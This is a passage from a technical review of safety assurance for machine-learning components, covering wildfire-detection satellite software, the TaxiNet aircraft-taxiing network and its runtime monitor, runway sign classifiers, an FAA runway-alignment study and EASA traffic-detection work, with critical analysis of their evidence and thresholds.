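The developers also ran the model on unlabelled images of Oregon, cutting each large picture into 1,428 tiles and reassembling the masks. They compared the results by eye and saw no missed fires.

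### Verification on five kinds of land

For verification, a team from another organisation collected Landsat 8 images from places far from the training region. The images covered temperate rainforest in New Zealand, farmland in North Dakota, urban land in Greater Tokyo, industry in southern New England and grassland on the Canadian prairie. The team varied the size of the fires and the amount of cloud, included images with no fire, and did not tell the developers which images were which.

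The model failed on every urban image, producing many false detections in each. It failed on only one other image, because the mask was too far from the real fire. Hawkins and colleagues were still investigating the reason.

The paper concludes that the model is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should state this as a limitation. It does not explain why the model failed there, but the training labels may well be the cause, given the paper's own warning about heat in towns. The discovery is a success for independent verification, since the internal tests had found no false positives. It also makes the robustness claim false as written, because urban land is one of the conditions in which the component must work.

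Excluding towns would make the claim hold, but the service might then miss fires at the edge of a town, which can threaten more people than fires in remote forest. The satellite would also need a map of where to suppress alerts, which the safety case does not describe, and somebody would have to decide how close to a town the exclusion begins.

The verification team also chose only fires less than 30 metres or more than 100 metres across. Fires under 30 metres are outside the scope of the safety case, and no images show fires from 30 to 90 metres across, a range that includes two of the three size classes in scope. The team used FIRMS to find the fires, so the results cannot show whether the component would detect fires that FIRMS misses.

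### The mission simulator

The deployment evidence comes from a simulator connected to real hardware, because the component had not been installed on a satellite. Craft Prospect ran the software on a development kit for a satellite computer, the Unibap iX5-100, and fed it Landsat 8 images of Oregon from a day in September 2020 with an especially large number of fires.

The computer took 4.84 seconds to turn a picture into an alert, just under the five seconds between pictures. If it took longer than five seconds, it would fall steadily behind during a pass, but none of the four ML safety requirements sets a time limit.

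Judging whether the alerts were correct was harder. The team had planned to check them against FIRMS, but its satellites had passed over at a different time and the fires had changed in between. Analysts instead inspected the images by eye, where active fire appeared bright blue. Many patches were a duller blue, so the analysts counted the errors three times, with increasingly strict rules for the doubtful cases. The pass produced 921 detections.

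| Rules for doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alerts | False alerts as a share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.85% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 9.44% |

Even by the strictest count, the rate of missed fires is 0.76%, far below the limit of 5%. This is good evidence that the component finds fires an analyst can see in the same picture, though it provides little information about fires too faint for either to notice.

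The evidence on false alerts is much weaker. Hawkins and colleagues write that the component met the limit of 52 false alerts under the first two sets of rules and "marginally missed" it under the third, where the count was 96. A year earlier, Ireland and colleagues had reported 53 false alerts under the moderate rules, which would be one over the limit. Hawkins and colleagues give 27 for the same rules and do not explain the change.

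A more serious problem is that the limit applies to a month, while the count comes from a single pass. Two passes like this one would break the limit under the moderate rules. A pass on an ordinary day would probably produce fewer false alerts, since there would be fewer smouldering patches to trigger them, but a month would include many passes. To warn of every fire within three hours, the satellites would have to image the whole of Oregon at least eight times a day. Even if half of those rounds took place in the dark, a limit of 52 a month would allow fewer than one false alert for every two daylight rounds. Adding satellites to meet the three-hour requirement therefore makes the false-alert requirement harder to meet.

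### Using the present service as the standard

The team required the new service to do at least as well as FIRMS on both missed fires and false alerts, and did not try to work out how many of either would be tolerable. Engineers often argue this way when they replace an existing system, because it lets them avoid putting a number on acceptable deaths. The argument depends on people having accepted the existing system for the same purpose, and on the comparison being fair.

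NASA's *LANCE Disclaimer*, which covers FIRMS, advises against using the data for tactical decisions or to learn about local conditions. Sending a fire crew to a location accurate to 200 metres is a local, tactical decision. The performance of FIRMS therefore shows what users currently tolerate from a source of background information, and they may need better performance from an emergency alert.

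The comparison also favours the new service. FIRMS reports about 5,000 wildfires a month across the United States, about 52 of them false. Hawkins and colleagues apply the national total to Oregon alone, calling it indicative of the performance needed there. Oregon makes up less than 3% of the country's area, so its share would be one or two false alerts a month if they were spread evenly, and somewhat more given how frequent wildfires are in the state.

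Comparing proportions avoids this difficulty and the one about months and passes. About 1% of FIRMS detections are false. For the new component, 2.85% of detections were false under the moderate rules and 9.44% under the strict ones, so it did worse than FIRMS under both. It did better only when the analysts resolved every doubtful case in its favour. The two services' errors may also occur in different places. The new component's errors cluster in towns, while NASA's *FIRMS FAQ* warns that very hot smoke plumes can cause false readings at night.

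Hawkins and colleagues point out that responders would have other sources of information and could check an alert against ground observations. Each satellite can also follow an alert with a small picture of the fire for someone to look at before sending a crew. These are good reasons to tolerate some false alerts, but they are weaker if responders receive the new alerts in addition to those from FIRMS, because two services with 52 false alerts each would produce up to 104.

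The team's other safeguard is to compare, on the ground, the satellites' detections with other fire data and update the software if it performs poorly. These checks would eventually reveal problems with the new camera or too many false alerts, but they would not happen in real time, so they could not stop the first bad alerts. They could also have the same problem as the simulator tests, in which FIRMS data from a different time of day was useless for checking individual fires.

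The standard has changed since the team set its limits. Ireland and colleagues based the figure of 52 on data from 2020 and deliberately made it a fixed number. NASA's *FIRMS* (2022) records the addition of Landsat fire data for the United States and Canada that autumn, and NASA has since begun to mark fixed sources of heat, such as landfill sites, so that users can discount them. FIRMS may also get worse, because NASA has no replacement for the morning pass of its ageing Terra satellite, though it is considering European data to fill the gap. A fixed limit prevents the new service from being judged against a declining one, but it also lets the service pass when it is worse than what responders already have.

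### No sign of a flight

The wildfire component does not appear to have flown. The University of York's project page, *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, reports a demonstration in the simulator but no launch. In 2022 Ireland and colleagues expected related cloud-detection software to fly on two satellites, and planned to demonstrate their wider processing system in orbit with the British manufacturer SSTL. The European Space Agency's page, *FIPC*, now lists the SSTL project as closed. Craft Prospect is also preparing its own satellite, mainly to test optical and quantum communications. Kulu's *OPS-SAT VOLT Spacecraft* listed it in December 2024 as expected to launch in 2026.

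According to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *FireSat satellites launch to boost global wildfire detection from space*, the company Muon Space launched a demonstration wildfire satellite in March 2025 and has since launched more. The demonstration satellite photographed a small roadside fire in Oregon. Muon Space and its partner, the Earth Fire Alliance, aim to image the whole world every hour by 2029. If they succeed, a new service that only matched the FIRMS of 2020 would be well behind the best one available.

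## A neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along a runway, as part of a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its safety case includes a check that runs while the system is operating, whereas Craft Prospect planned to check its satellites' alerts only afterwards.

A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error, which is its sideways distance from the centreline, and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the runway's. A controller with no machine learning uses both estimates to steer. The hazard is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the pavement.

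### A safety case with a live calculation in it

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and their colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center built what they call a dynamic assurance case for TaxiNet. An assurance case is a safety case broadened to cover other properties, such as reliability. Theirs contains a written argument in GSN, a model of the barriers between a fault and an accident, and calculations that use data from the running system.

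These calculations are used both during and between taxi runs. During a run, software estimates whether the aircraft is within its permitted distance of the centreline, and can slow or stop it. Between runs, engineers use the accumulated records to revise their estimates of risk and, if necessary, the written argument. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) keeps the argument unchanged during a run because its main purpose is to convince people. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) adds that engineers should not need to change the argument often, because one that needs changing after operation was invalid to begin with.

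During a run, the software checks the claim that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. Professional pilots helped to set that limit. Exceeding this limit is not itself an accident, but an aircraft that stays close to the centreline is less likely to leave the runway.

### How the monitor computes the probability

The runtime monitor has no direct measurement of the aircraft's true position, so it infers the position with a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that links uncertain quantities from one moment to the next. It works as follows:

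1. The model divides the width of the runway into nine strips. Seven narrow strips cover the 4 metres around the centreline, and two wide ones run from there to the edges.
2. When a picture arrives, a set of 280 decision trees, separate from TaxiNet's neural network, gives each strip a probability of containing the aircraft.
3. The model also predicts the position from the moment before, using the aircraft's earlier probable position and TaxiNet's earlier estimates of distance and heading, since those estimates determined how the controller steered.
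4. If an anomaly detector rejects the picture, the model no longer treats it as a good guide to the position.
5. The model combines this information into one probability for each strip and adds up the seven inner strips. The sum is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline.

The model then forecasts about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds, without any new images. Asaadi and colleagues based that period on the time the aircraft would take to run off the side after crossing the 2-metre limit. The forecast should become less certain with each step.

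The model was built from about 37,000 flight simulator pictures, each recorded with the aircraft's true position. These were different pictures from the ones used to train TaxiNet, but they came from the same range of simulated conditions.

In the illustrated scenario, the probabilities for the seven inner strips add up to about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance that the aircraft is outside the limit. The claim fails when this chance reaches 30%, so here it holds and the aircraft can continue. The software combines this result with a simple model of how likely an overrun is, and issues a command to continue, slow down or stop.

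The project's industrial partners chose the 30% threshold using engineering judgement, to avoid overruns without stopping the aircraft too often. It allows an aircraft to keep going with a 29% chance that it has already crossed the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often a crossing leads to an overrun, which Asaadi and colleagues do not report.

### Testing the monitor against TaxiNet's own estimate

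A monitor is useful only if it detects errors that the component misses. Asaadi and colleagues tested this with two versions of TaxiNet, trained in different conditions. They compared the monitor's results with those obtained by relying on TaxiNet's own position estimate. In this table, a violation is a moment when the aircraft was outside the limit, and a false alarm is a moment when it was inside the limit but judged to be outside.

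| TaxiNet's training conditions | Test conditions | Violations recognised: TaxiNet | Violations recognised: monitor | False alarms: TaxiNet | False alarms: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
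| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the monitor. TaxiNet's training data included no overcast skies, and when the aircraft was outside the limit under one, the network almost always placed it inside. The monitor detected 99% of these violations, but it also raised false alarms a fifth of the time when the aircraft was inside the limit.

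In the last row the monitor missed one violation in five, even though the weather was clear in both training and testing. Asaadi and colleagues do not say how many violations each test contained, so it is hard to know how far to trust the perfect scores. They also tested only the yes-or-no verdict. To show that a probability of 95% is accurate, they would need to check that the aircraft was inside the limit about 95% of the time when the monitor gave that figure.

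### Searching for conditions that defeat TaxiNet

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a different group, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, had tried to make TaxiNet fail. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulated scenarios and looks for those in which a system breaks its requirements. The study was only partly independent, since two of its five authors worked at Boeing, which also supplied the system and the requirement. But Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect gaps.

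The researchers described the possible scenarios in Scenic, a programming language that lets users assign a probability distribution to each feature of a scene. Their program picked a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six types of cloud, and an amount of rain. It placed the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway, and pointing up to 30 degrees off course. TaxiNet then ran for 30 seconds in the X-Plane flight simulator.

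Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a tighter limit than the one in the assurance case. Because many runs began further out, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway altogether. (These figures come from a copy of TaxiNet that the Berkeley team trained after Boeing had shared the training details. The original gave similar results.)

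These are not estimates of failure rates in service, because few aircraft would start a taxi run 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees the wrong way. The value of the study is in the causes it found:

- **Early morning.** TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline in dim light.
- **Shadows.** Soon after noon the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture and moved across it during the afternoon. TaxiNet performed erratically on clear afternoons, and much better at 2 pm under dark cloud.
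- **A runway intersection.** Another runway crossed the test runway about 1,450 metres along, where the markings disappeared. TaxiNet veered completely off the runway there.

Fremont and colleagues confirmed the effect of shadows by switching off shadow rendering in the simulator, which removed the afternoon fluctuations. They also repeated the failed runs using the true distance and heading instead of the neural network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

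They retrained the network on new images from their own scenarios, using the same number of images as before.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread scenarios | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

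Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the intersection was harder to fix. The last version rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed from the centreline by several metres, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the version that scored 82% with 20% more images, all of the intersection, and its score fell to 73%. Adding examples of each discovered failure can therefore make the system worse overall, so developers need to repeat all the tests after every change.

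Fremont and colleagues conclude that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy. The 86% success rate applies only to one simulator and to scenarios much like those that produced the new training images.

### Can the monitor recognise what it has never seen?

The VerifAI tests did not include the monitor, so they cannot show whether it would have stopped the aircraft before the intersection, only which conditions it would have to handle. Asaadi and colleagues drew their data from clear and overcast weather between 07:30 and 14:00. TaxiNet had clear trouble with shadows between 14:00 and 15:00, and Fremont and colleagues also tested it in rain and before 07:30. If the monitor learned from the same narrow range of conditions as TaxiNet, both could fail together.

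Asaadi and colleagues answer that the monitor becomes less certain when its inputs differ from the data used to build it, because they designed it to spread the probability evenly across positions instead of settling on one. They consider this more cautious than TaxiNet, which produces a single estimate however unfamiliar the image is.

But equal probabilities across the nine strips would not trigger their own rule. Seven of the strips are inside the limit, so the probability of being outside would be 2/9, or 22%, and the claim fails only at 30%. Under that rule alone, the monitor would let the aircraft continue even with no information about its position. The model of overrun risk might still lead the software to slow the aircraft, but Asaadi and colleagues do not give enough detail to tell.

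An unfamiliar picture also may not produce an even spread. A decision tree sorts every picture into one of the groups it formed during training, so the trees can give a confident wrong answer about a scene unlike any of their examples. The system therefore relies heavily on its anomaly detector to catch such scenes. Asaadi and colleagues added the detector because their earlier work had shown that unusual images could mislead TaxiNet's neural network, but they do not report how many unusual images it catches or how many normal ones it rejects, a figure that was very important for SMIRK.

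Denney and colleagues later presented examples in which the monitor faced shadows, an obscured centreline and an intersection with no centreline. The examples show the intended response, which consists of a forecast, a check for anomalies and a command to the aircraft, but they do not include success rates.

Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They call their validation "admittedly not exhaustive", report that they struggled to get enough useful data, and accept that the monitor's validity depends partly on the data behind it. They also argue that the model is simple enough for engineers to inspect and formally verify, and they plan to develop assurance for the monitor itself. Inspection could reveal the problem with the 30% rule but could not provide evidence about unrecorded conditions.

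### Keeping the aircraft out of unfamiliar conditions

Another approach is to forbid operation in conditions where the neural network is known to perform badly. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) studied a system of the same design, also using a wing camera and the X-Plane simulator. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so they used a statistical model to choose the most informative tests, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

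The developers trained the network only on images from 9 am. It performed satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. This agrees with Fremont and colleagues' findings, although He and Schumann used a much looser limit of 40 feet (about 12 metres) from the centreline.

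These results led to a rule that the system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. A clock can enforce this rule without relying on the neural network. The rule still permits half an hour of operation after performance begins to drop, and it would need changing for a runway that faces another direction or a season with longer shadows.

He and Schumann also simulated dirt on the camera lens. One network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the picture, while a second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. They propose a monitor that switches to the second network when dirt appears in those places, and to a conventional fallback system when neither network is good enough.

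Some of their other rules rely on the neural network's own output. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is on the right of the runway and pointing further right for more than ten seconds. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the left, the alarm will not sound. He and Schumann add satellite navigation as a second source, though they do not treat its measurements as verified. They report no results from runs in which the monitor switched between networks.

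### Risk that builds up between runs

A system can also become less safe because people gradually relax its safeguards. For example, if an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, operators might let TaxiNet continue for longer before a safeguard intervenes. If nothing goes wrong, the new setting becomes normal. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this practical drift and show how engineers could detect it by using operational records to update the estimated risk.

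The paper's example uses invented numbers and concerns a safeguard that disconnects the neural network when it can no longer be trusted. Suppose the safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 75%. After operators relax it, it works in six of ten taxi operations. The updated estimate is (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or about 71%.

Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, the two changes increase the probability of an overrun from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. The risk category stays at "low", although an overrun is now 1.49 times as likely. If operators then relax the emergency braking as well, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original. The calculation can show this increase before any aircraft leaves the runway.

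The result depends heavily on what counts as a test of the safeguard. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as six successes. But when they update the estimate for obscured markings, they assume that the markings were obscured only in the four operations with a failure. If the safeguard wasn't needed in the other six, it failed all four times it was needed, and its estimated reliability should be 24/36, or 67%.

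The baseline risk also conflicts with the paper's example target. That target allows one overrun per million taxi operations, which becomes one in 100,000 for a setting that accounts for a tenth of all operations. The paper assumes that the baseline meets the target, but the baseline is higher, at 1.60 in 100,000.

Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt calculated probabilities for such rare events. They suggest paying more attention to relative changes, such as the 50% increase, than to the absolute figures. Relative changes help engineers notice when a system is getting worse, but a regulator deciding whether to approve it still needs to know whether the starting risk is acceptable.

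### Trials with a crew on board

Boeing has since worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a more ambitious taxiing system than TaxiNet, which only had to follow a line. Boeing says the partnership aims to test future requirements for machine learning on aircraft. According to EASA's second concept paper on machine learning, the system receives taxi instructions by radio, plans a route and steers the aircraft between the gate and the runway. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and Boeing planned to add cameras to classify them.

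Boeing (2025) reported tests with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California. Engineers in a trailer typed in taxi instructions from air traffic control and sent them to the aircraft. The crew accepted the instructions and either steered by hand or switched on the automatic system. The team simulated normal airport traffic because the real runway was much quieter. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, links the demonstrations to the EASA project. EASA (2025) lists the project as BEACON in a conference programme, with Dragos Margineantu, who also worked on the VerifAI study, among the speakers.

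The main safeguard in this design is the flight crew, who watch the system and can override it at any time. The crew can notice a missing centreline or a strange shadow without having seen thousands of examples, but they must be paying attention and react in time. For TaxiNet, Asaadi and colleagues allowed only about two seconds between crossing the 2-metre limit and leaving the runway. An airliner's margin may be different, and a safety case that relies on its pilots would need evidence of how quickly they take over after a long period without problems.

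Boeing's account of the tests does not include error rates or the number of times the crew had to intervene. In June 2025 its engineers were still analysing the data to see whether everything had worked as designed. EASA has promised a report when the project ends. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

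## Runway recognition systems argued under aviation rules

The researchers who studied TaxiNet could choose the form of their safety case. A company that wants to sell airborne software has less freedom, because it normally must meet a list of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for such software. Engineers first assess the possible consequences of the software failing, and the result sets its design assurance level. More severe consequences lead to a level with more objectives.

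| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Steering an aircraft along the runway after landing |
| B | Hazardous | Taxiing without a pilot by reading airport signs (level A on some aircraft) |
| C | Major | Braking at a "do not enter" sign if the pilot does not react |
| D | Minor | Reading signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them |
| E | None | Passenger entertainment |

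At level D, developers mainly have to write high-level requirements, review them and test the program against them. From level C upwards they must also verify low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to turn directly into code, and measure how much of the code their tests run. An assessor learns little about a neural network from either step, because the network's behaviour comes from its weights.

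### Reading airport signs at level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a prototype of a hypothetical product, the Runway Sign Classifier, to see how far existing design assurance objectives could apply to machine learning. A neural network finds signs in a camera image and labels each as an instruction or information. Conventional software then reads the text.

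Their most important reinterpretation is to count the training images as part of the high-level requirements, since the images determine what the network does. Reviewers can then check the images for accuracy and consistency, as they would check written requirements. The paper goes through the 11 development and verification objectives for level D:

| Treatment | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Tested on a PC | The program meets its requirements; it copes with abnormal inputs |
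| Reviewed by colleagues | Requirements are accurate and consistent; tests cover all of them |
| Met by reinterpretation, with some review | Requirements exist; they comply with the system requirements; they trace back to them |
| Met by labelling every requirement as new | Requirements with no source higher up go to the safety assessment |
| Left out | Software architecture; loading onto the aircraft's computer; compatibility with that computer |

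Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet every necessary objective at level D. They left out three objectives because they saw nothing in them specific to machine learning. That reason is doubtful for one of them, compatibility with the aircraft's computer, because moving a network to a smaller computer can change its answers.

The test evidence is thin. The team used 500 images from a flight simulator, 150 of them for testing, and about 50 real images taken mostly from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test set, against a requirement of 95%. The team chose the numbers in its system requirements arbitrarily.

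The paper calls this measure "precision", but it is the number of correct detections divided by the number of real signs, so false detections do not lower it. The robustness tests do include images of text that is not on a sign. But when a real sign is in poor visibility, the network passes if it either detects the sign correctly or detects nothing, so a network that never reported anything would pass every robustness test.

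The team also examined failures on the simulated test images, improved the data and tested again. This is a good way to develop a network, but it means the final score is no longer independent evidence. The 50 real images are too few to make up for that. Even if each showed one sign and the network found them all, the true miss rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, above the permitted 5%. Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept, not to test exhaustively, and at level D the pilot can still see the signs.

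### A second network for level C

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, extended the system to level C, where it could trigger a warning or automatic braking. They added a second network of a different design, which different people developed in another programming language with images from another flight simulator. A monitor compares the two networks' answers and marks the output as invalid if they disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes overlap too little. The team argues that each network needs to meet only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

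This argument depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. If both miss a sign, the monitor detects no disagreement. If only one misses it, the monitor blocks the other's correct answer. Blocking it is sensible when the main danger is a false report, but a system meant to stop an aircraft at a "do not enter" sign must also avoid missing signs.

The team set the overlap threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They therefore based it on how often users can tolerate losing the output, not on how much disagreement is safe. The threshold is also looser than the test for a single network, which required a box to overlap the correct one by more than 50%.

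To improve traceability, the team tagged each image with the data requirements it satisfies, such as the airport, weather and distance. The tags make it easy to find conditions with too few images, but they cannot show whether the data requirements are the right ones. For example, the team kept the original system's functional requirements, which include recognising signs up to 75 metres away, but the new data requirements list only distances from 10 to 16 metres.

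EASA might also reject the reduction to level D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, says that EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system.

### The FAA study of runway alignment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering another basis for approving software that does not fit the existing standards. Developers would have to show that a product has three Overarching Properties:

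- **Intent:** the behaviour the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies these properties to a hypothetical level A system. The FAA published the report but says it is not FAA policy. After touchdown, the system estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline, as TaxiNet does. Three cameras each feed a separate unit consisting of a neural network and a filter that rejects unusual images. A conventional flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

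For Intent, the developers must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the training data suit the operating conditions, and that the network will not operate outside the scope of its training. For Correctness, they must show that the network meets those requirements, using data kept separate from development. They check the network once after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

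Innocuity is the hardest of the three, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts that serve a requirement and parts that do not. Paul and colleagues therefore ask for a list of every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. Each item on the list must have a requirement that deals with it, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

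Paul and colleagues accept that such a list is hard to prove complete, and they say theirs is incomplete. But they count any network behaviour that can lead to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, including a wrong answer to an ordinary image. This definition covers unforeseen mistakes, but it means another part of the system has to catch them.

In the example, the flight management system must announce a failure when the results from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The rule does not apply if two units agree on the same wrong position. The published requirements do not call for three different networks, so all three units could make the same mistake where the runway markings disappear. The requirement also does not specify what must act on the announcement in the version with no human supervisor.

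The argument also depends on assumptions about the rest of the aircraft. Images must go through identical processing in development, testing and flight. Other engineers must show that the conventional equipment works and that the flight management system meets its requirements.

The example requirements do not yet satisfy the Intent property. They require the network to compute the aircraft's heading but omit its distance from the centreline and set no limit on error. Paul and colleagues present them as illustrations and leave the quality of the main data requirement out of scope.

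The network is a public model trained on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway. All the images come from a camera on the right wing, although the proposed system also has cameras on the left wing and the nose. The model's average squared error, which combines distance and heading, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. A similar model trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. These results show that performance depends heavily on the training conditions, but without an error limit they cannot show that any of the models is good enough.

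Paul and colleagues leave several basic questions open: how to define an unusual image well enough to design the filter, how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test efficiently whether data represent a complex environment, and how to detect a network's failures during operation. They have published a plan for an argument, with examples but without the evidence its premises require.

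### Spotting other aircraft

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked on related questions in two joint projects. The first studied visual landing guidance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which studied a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. A neural network examines each image, and conventional software combines its detections into tracks. One version advises the pilot, and the other sends the tracks to an autonomous flight system.

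The projects developed a process called learning assurance. Much like AMLAS, it goes from requirements and data through training to tests on data kept out of training. Cima and colleagues pay more attention to the steps after those tests. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as required. They then check independently that the team used the data correctly, and verify the component and the system against their requirements.

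Cima and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. In simplified form:

average error in operation < error measured in development + ε

The margin ε shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that with about 15,000 independent test images, a tester can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate. A margin of a tenth of a percentage point would require about 1.5 million images by the same bound. Successive video frames are not independent, so a long recording provides much less evidence than the same number of independent images.

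The bound holds only if the development data and the images captured in flight are independent samples from the same operating conditions. It also covers only the average error, so a detector could satisfy the bound and still perform badly against a particular background. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend checking performance separately in different conditions and looking for systematic errors, and they give the example of a detector that consistently mistakes traffic cones for helicopters.

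They suggest finding unfamiliar inputs by monitoring known conditions, such as altitude and time of day, and image properties, such as brightness and contrast. These checks may miss more complicated differences, but comparing the images directly is impractical because each tile the network examines contains 786,432 numbers. An autoencoder like SMIRK's can compress the tiles first. If the compressed flight data differ from the compressed training data, the originals differ too, but a match does not prove that the originals match, because the compression may have discarded the difference. Developers still have to estimate how often unfamiliar images would get past the checks.

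Cima and colleagues also object to using a monitor instead of assuring the network. A monitor may need to be as good as the network at interpreting the scene, and even a perfect one would only detect the network's failures, not prevent them. Stopping the aircraft in response may not be safe either, since a stationary aircraft on a runway can be in danger. They argue that the network, the tracking software and the check for unfamiliar inputs should together have a high assurance level.

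The hazard analysis is the most complete part of the published argument. It lists 17 failure conditions and rates the severity of each. If the system fails without warning while another aircraft is a threat, for example, the failure is rated hazardous in the version that assists a pilot and catastrophic in the autonomous version. The ratings for the pilot-assistance version assume that pilots will keep looking for traffic as carefully as before, even though the system is there to help them do it.

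Readers cannot follow the argument from these hazards to the network's performance. The public version of the report omits the fault tree, the assignment of assurance levels, and the analysis of how the network and the tracking software work together. It also gives no error rates for the detector.

### Generalisation, traceability and unintended behaviour

| | Runway Sign Classifier | Runway alignment | Traffic detection |
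|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Small tests, mostly on simulated images | Errors on one simulated runway, with no limit to compare them with | A bound on average error, without published values |
| Traceability | From written requirements to individual images | From hazards to requirements on the training data | From operating conditions to the data |
| Unintended behaviour | Abnormal images and, at level C, a comparison of two networks | A requirement for each known failure condition | Checks for unfamiliar images and methods for exposing misleading cues |
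| State of the argument | Nearly complete at level D, with weak evidence | A plan with worked examples | A method and a hazard analysis, with key parts confidential |

None of the three can trace a requirement past the training data to the learned behaviour. Even the links to the data can be checked by hand only when the dataset is small. A few people can review the 275 images used to train the first sign network, but not the 179,000 used for runway alignment.

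Developers can make generalisation easier by reducing the new conditions a network will encounter. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector trained on every runway where it will be used, an approach the paper calls healthy overfitting. The detector would still encounter new weather, light and obstructions. Its target failure rate is one in 10,000 approaches, and testers would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence.

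Cima and colleagues suggest looking for unintended behaviour by generating images that make the network respond as strongly as possible. These images might reveal, for example, that the network recognises helicopters by a company logo. Finding no unintended behaviour this way does not prove that none exists.

### Rules and approvals in 2025 and 2026

Aviation still has no settled standard for learned components. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a draft third issue of its technical guidance for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error,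 and operations with no human present.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027. The two organisations have already published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, but SAE says the taxonomy is not intended as guidance.

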